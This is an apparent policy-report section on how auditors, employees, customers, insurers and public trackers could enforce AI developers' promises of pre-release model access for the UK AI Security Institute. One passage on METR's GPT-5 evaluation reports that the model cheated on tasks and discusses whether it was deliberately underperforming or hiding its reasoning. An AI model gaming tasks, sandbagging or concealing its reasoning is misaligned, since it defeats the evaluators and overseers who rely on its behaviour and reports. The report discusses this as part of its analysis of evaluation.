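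A conflict with the United States would be harder to solve by drafting a better law. Formal EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg. The American government has already used export restrictions to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models. If it forbade a company to give a new model to European testers while the Commission demanded access, the company could not obey both. The company could avoid the problem by not selling the model in the EU. Europeans would then lose a product they might have wanted, but the Commission would have kept an untested model off the EU market.

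## Auditors, employees and customers as enforcers

Regulators usually act only after someone reports a breach, and a court case can outlast several generations of models. Auditors, employees, customers and campaigners may notice a broken access promise sooner, and some of them can punish the company without suing it. Other industries have relied on this kind of pressure for decades, and researchers have measured how well it worked.

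### Voluntary schemes in other industries

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel persistent offenders, but one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 it had expelled nobody for breaking the codes, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

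King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a voluntary scheme could easily appear to succeed even if it had no effect.

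The Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care because each company writes its own framework and reports on itself. A company with a poor record has the same reason to sign, because membership makes it look more like its rivals. But there are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, so they can watch each other more easily. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a more successful scheme in the American nuclear industry that also had few members. Those running it could pass their findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear operators faced little competition, unlike AI developers, which compete fiercely.

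Outside audits may make a voluntary scheme work better. ISO 14001 is an international standard that requires a factory to set up a system for finding and correcting environmental problems. Most participants hire an outside auditor to certify the system and recheck it every year. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 large American facilities, 151 of them certified by December 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent violating clean air rules by about 25 days a year.

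This estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction for the fact that facilities chose whether to join. The study's simple averages show certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and others 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. To make the correction, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions influenced its decision to join but had no other effect on whether it obeyed the rules. That is debatable, because a facility with higher emissions may find the rules harder to meet. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a second study, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others. But *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu) lists several studies that found no link between the standard and environmental performance.

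From 2005, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program required every member to be certified by an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities.

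The results may be mixed partly because certifiers mainly check whether a company has suitable procedures. An auditor could similarly confirm that an AI company has a procedure for sharing models with AISI without finding out whether AISI received any. The better results for ISO 14001 also concerned rules that the government already enforced. They suggest that audits can help companies obey a law such as California's SB 53, but are weaker evidence that audits can help companies keep a pledge that no law requires. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes need both an impartial check on compliance and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

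Corporate emissions targets are a closer parallel to access promises, because companies announce them publicly and anyone can note the deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets expired in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320 had stopped mentioning their targets by 2021 without disclosing the result, though some had replaced them with more ambitious ones. Jiang, Kim and Lu calculated that 63% of the companies in this group with absolute targets would have missed them. If that share held for all 320, about 200 companies missed their targets without saying so.

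Journalists covered only three of the 88 recorded failures, and in all three cases the company had already admitted the failure in its own reports. On average, the companies that failed suffered no significant fall in their share price, environmental ratings or media coverage, although announcing the targets had improved their ratings and coverage.

Publicity may have hurt the few companies that received it. FedEx shares did 4.2% worse than expected, and Kraft Heinz shares 5.8% worse, around the time of articles about their missed targets. These are only two cases, and other news may have contributed. If publicity was the cause, investors penalized companies for admitting failure but not those that kept quiet about it.

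AI companies get much more press coverage than most of the companies in that sample, so journalists would probably catch a larger share of their broken promises. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions were less likely to let a target disappear. But the researchers could often use emissions data to work out whether a company that had gone silent about its target had met it, whereas outsiders have no similar data on how many days AISI spent with a model.

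### Who could do the checking

The people who might enforce an access promise differ in what they know and how much they risk by acting on it:

| Monitor | What it can see | Whom it depends on | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, for access and often for fees | Report the breach or refuse to approve the company's account |
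| Employee | Internal messages, dates and sometimes the model itself | The company, for a salary and often shares | Tell a manager, a regulator or the press |
| Business or government customer | What the supplier discloses or the contract lets it check | The supplier, if switching is difficult | Withhold payment, refuse an upgrade or leave |
| Insurer | Answers on an application and any audit it requires | Companies that buy its policies | Raise the price, refuse cover or dispute a claim |
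| Public tracker | Published documents and press reports | Donors | Publicise the breach or complain to a regulator |

### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed private audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the whole company where possible, because even a careful test of its best-known product can miss a riskier model that the company uses internally or supplies to one customer.

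The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through an API and, largely, the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months | Deeper access to models, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
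| AAL-3 | Several years | Access to the internals of every model and the right to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the last two levels were based on the assumption that companies and others would soon invest heavily in the necessary technology. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

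If a company promised AISI access to every new model but left one off the list it gave its auditor, an auditor at the first level would have little chance of noticing. At the second level, the auditor could read records of the decision to release each model and ask staff when AISI received it. The auditor would also check that the model it examined was the one in use. Only the two highest levels aim to catch a company that is deliberately hiding something.

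### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that gets most of its income from a few large clients has a strong reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop major accounting frauds. There are fewer frontier AI developers than large listed companies, so an AI auditor would find a lost client harder to replace.

The proposal would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. For example, all developers could pay into a fund that chose and paid the auditors.

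Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. At present, auditors mostly risk losing a client by being too strict, and the threat of losing accreditation would give them a reason not to be too lenient.

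An auditor cannot make a company release a model to AISI, but it can give the company a reason not to refuse. Under the proposal, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion if the company withheld information without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. That would matter most to investors, customers or regulators who required a clean report. If nobody required one, the company could end the contract and hire another auditor.

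Employees of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company helped write the proposal, and all three organizations could gain work or influence if audits became common. Those employees' experience also taught them what evaluators need. A more serious weakness is that the system does not yet exist on the scale the proposal describes. A company that signed the September accord with President Trump could probably meet its 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor by paying for a few weeks of testing at the lowest level.

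### Reviewing one promise at a time

Checking whether a company kept an access promise is much simpler than auditing its safety, because the reviewer would not have to judge whether any model was dangerous. The reviewer would need a list of the company's models with their release dates, records of when each tester connected, and confirmation from the testers. A small team could probably do this in days for a fraction of the cost of an AAL-1 audit.

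In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own rules. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a review roughly every year, covering the policy's main procedural commitments. Such a review might not have covered AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had made no promise about it in that policy. The company paying for a review usually decides which promises the reviewer checks, so it can leave out the ones it has broken.

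Many developers do not promise to audit themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. These companies may have such staff without mentioning them, but an outside reviewer would have less evidence to examine if nobody inside the company had kept records.

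### What METR could and could not check

Even a well-regarded evaluator may have to take a lot on trust, as METR's work on GPT-5 shows. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that it used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

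Those answers came from OpenAI, the company whose model METR was evaluating. METR could see how GPT-5 behaved and read its reasoning, but its API access did not show how OpenAI had trained the model. If OpenAI had trained it to hide certain thoughts, the reasoning might still have looked normal. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's answers were false, but if they were, METR's conclusion could be wrong too.

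Readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had told METR. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from the public report, including details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. The list is useful because readers can see what kind of evidence is missing, which they can't do with most redacted reports.

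OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR noted that no other report on its website at the time had required this approval. It then accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and later for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also depended on facts about its development. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because OpenAI had not changed the model's design or training incentives in ways that would affect the risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers to a questionnaire it had first used in its study of four companies. METR therefore now asks for this information routinely but still relies on the developer to provide it accurately.

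METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR does not accept payment for these evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It therefore has no fee to lose by criticising a company, but under an agreement like the one for GPT-5, it would need OpenAI's approval to publish a complaint based on confidential information. METR protected its credibility by disclosing these limits, which gave readers a reason to treat its conclusions with some caution.

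### When the law protects a whistleblower

Employees often know more about a broken promise than auditors do. An engineer who set up AISI's account can see when it became active, and a manager may have read the email postponing the test. Employees also have the most to lose by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

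Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking an access promise is usually legal. An employee therefore has to connect the broken promise to some other legal duty. Suppose she knows that AISI had two days with a model when the company had promised 20:

| What else is true | Law that might protect her | Whom she could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The promise was in the company's published safety framework | California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company |
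| A listed company told investors that AISI had 20 days | The Sarbanes–Oxley Act | A federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor |
| The company told the European Commission that AISI had 20 days | The EU's whistleblower directive | An internal reporting channel or a public authority |
| The promise was only in a non-binding memorandum, and the company said nothing false | Probably none | Nobody, with any certainty of protection |

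SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken a statute. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

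SB 53's list of people an employee may tell omits outside evaluators, foreign government bodies and the press. An employee who told AISI that her company had supplied the wrong version of a model might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general. This gap is significant because AISI could act on the information immediately by asking for the correct version.

Google DeepMind has many staff in London, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 applies. It protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and revealing a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety. The Act could therefore protect a worker who reported a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had tested, even if the company had broken no law. But the worker would need some reason to think the model was dangerous, and might not have one without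 the outside test.

If a whistleblower's information leads the Securities and Exchange Commission to collect more than $1 million in a securities case, the commission also pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the amount collected. In a case the size of Vale's $55.9 million settlement, the reward would be about $5.6 million to $16.8 million. This gives staff a reason to report false statements made to investors, including those by private companies, but not to report a missed test that the company never lied about.

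A whistleblower who was fired and won her case might get her job back or compensation for lost pay, but that would not make the company keep its promise to give AISI the model. Her main contribution would be the evidence she gave a regulator or a court.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate enforcement of confidentiality from retaliation. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

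The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI might have authorised the researchers to work with METR but not to share particular documents or use particular channels. A company has good reasons to protect unreleased models, and evaluators would lose access if their contacts leaked material. But a company could also use a confidentiality policy to punish staff for being too frank with an evaluator. To decide between the two accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages and the instructions OpenAI had given the researchers.

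The dispute matters for access promises whoever is right, because evaluators learn a lot from the people who built a model. If those people are unsure what they may say, they may answer fewer questions, and the evaluator may not notice that anything is missing. An access agreement could reduce this risk by naming the staff who may speak to the evaluator, describing what they may share, and barring the company from punishing anyone who stays within those limits.

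### Making access a condition of purchase

Customers can enforce a standard without the state's help. Potoski and Prakash note that Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification, which could cost more than $100,000 per facility. A supplier that wanted Ford's business had to pay for an outside audit that no law required. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Companies pay for its approval when buyers avoid products that lack it.

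A hospital group could do something similar with a clause like this invented one:

> The supplier will not move the customer to a new model until the UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that it had the model for at least 20 business days before release. Until then, the supplier will keep the current model available at the same price. If it does not, the customer may end the contract and recover any fees paid in advance.

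The hospital would not have to show that the untested model had harmed anyone. It could stay on the old model, which would also reduce the supplier's income from launching early. But the clause works only if AISI is willing to confirm the dates, so the British government would have to be more open, at least with customers, about which models it receives.

Losing a fairly small group of customers could cost a company more than it gains by skipping a test. The company in the earlier example has annual revenue of $50 billion and gains about $38 million in revenue by launching two weeks early. Suppose customers responsible for 5% of its revenue, or $2.5 billion, had the right to leave. If customers accounting for 2% of that amount left for a year, the company would lose $50 million in revenue.

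Most customers could not negotiate such a clause. An individual subscriber accepts the company's standard terms, and a small business may not have lawyers to draft its own. Even a large customer may decide it needs the newest model more than it needs the test, particularly if its competitors already use that model. The clause would be more credible if many buyers adopted the same wording, so that none had to negotiate alone.

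Governments are better placed to insist, because they buy on a large scale and can impose the same terms across many departments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into public purchasing, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence. Some of the necessary tools exist. The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, which include a right to audit the supplier. In December 2025 the White House's budget office told American agencies to add terms on political neutrality to their contracts for language models and to obtain documents about each model.

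Neither of these requires a supplier to give a body such as AISI a model before release. Large AI contracts are rarely public in full, so a buyer may already have such a term without outsiders knowing. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending audit requirements in January 2026, which suggests that these requirements were not yet common.

A government's interests as a buyer can also differ from the public's. A defence ministry might test a model thoroughly for its own use and keep the results secret. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from the British, so an American purchasing rule might not have helped AISI. A purchasing rule helps outsiders most if it requires the company to publish who tested the model and when.

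### What insurers could add

An insurer that covers an AI company or a business using its models has to estimate the chance of an expensive accident. It could charge lower premiums to companies that let outsiders test their models. Brundage and colleagues report that the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for this purpose. An insurer can also require answers that the public never sees. If a company lied about outside testing on its application, the insurer could often refuse to pay a later claim.

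This could be a strong incentive, but only if the policy covers AI risks, because a company with no cover for AI accidents can't lose a discount by skipping a test. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude these risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require AI companies that sell to the public sector to have explicit cover.

An insurer also cares about the claims it might have to pay, which can be much smaller than the harm a model does. Policies cap the payout, so under a $100 million limit, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one. Insurers may therefore focus mostly on frequent, moderate losses such as those from faulty advice or leaked data. AISI concentrates on rare and much larger dangers, so an insurer might be satisfied with tests that AISI would consider inadequate.

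### What public trackers catch and miss

Non-profit groups and researchers have built several public records of what AI companies promise and do. They are good at noticing changes to published documents. Without help from the companies, Stelling and colleagues spotted weakened safety frameworks this way, and The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own documents. But Stelling and colleagues pointed out that if a company publishes no record of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable update from a weakened commitment.

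Trackers have been much worse at finding out whether companies actually give access to their models. Journalists with inside sources, not trackers, revealed that AISI had not been given access to Claude 3 and Mythos 5.1, and that the White House had asked companies to withhold models. Wang and colleagues count only what companies themselves publish, and a method like theirs could not have found these cases.

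Campaigners can sometimes get a company to disclose information that trackers don't have access to. For example, PauseAI's open letter led Google to confirm when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Specific questions seem to work better than general scores, because a company can ignore a grade of C+ more easily than a question about when it gave a tester a model.

Trackers do not depend on developers for early access, so they can criticise developers freely. They do depend on donors, and some campaign for stricter regulation or a halt to AI development, so readers should check their evidence as carefully as a company's. Trackers also depend on companies for information, such as answers to voluntary surveys.

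A tracker cannot punish a company, but it can supply evidence to those who can, such as attorneys general, investors and customers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

Trackers could catch more broken promises by using the method from the study of emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues started with a list of every target due in 2020, which is how they found the 320 that had disappeared. A tracker that waited for reports of broken promises would have missed nearly all of them. An AI tracker could list every promise of access and every new model, then ask the company and the named tester on launch day whether the tester had received the model. Many would decline to answer, but the tracker could publish each refusal with its date, and a company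 that answered for one model and refused for the next would attract attention.
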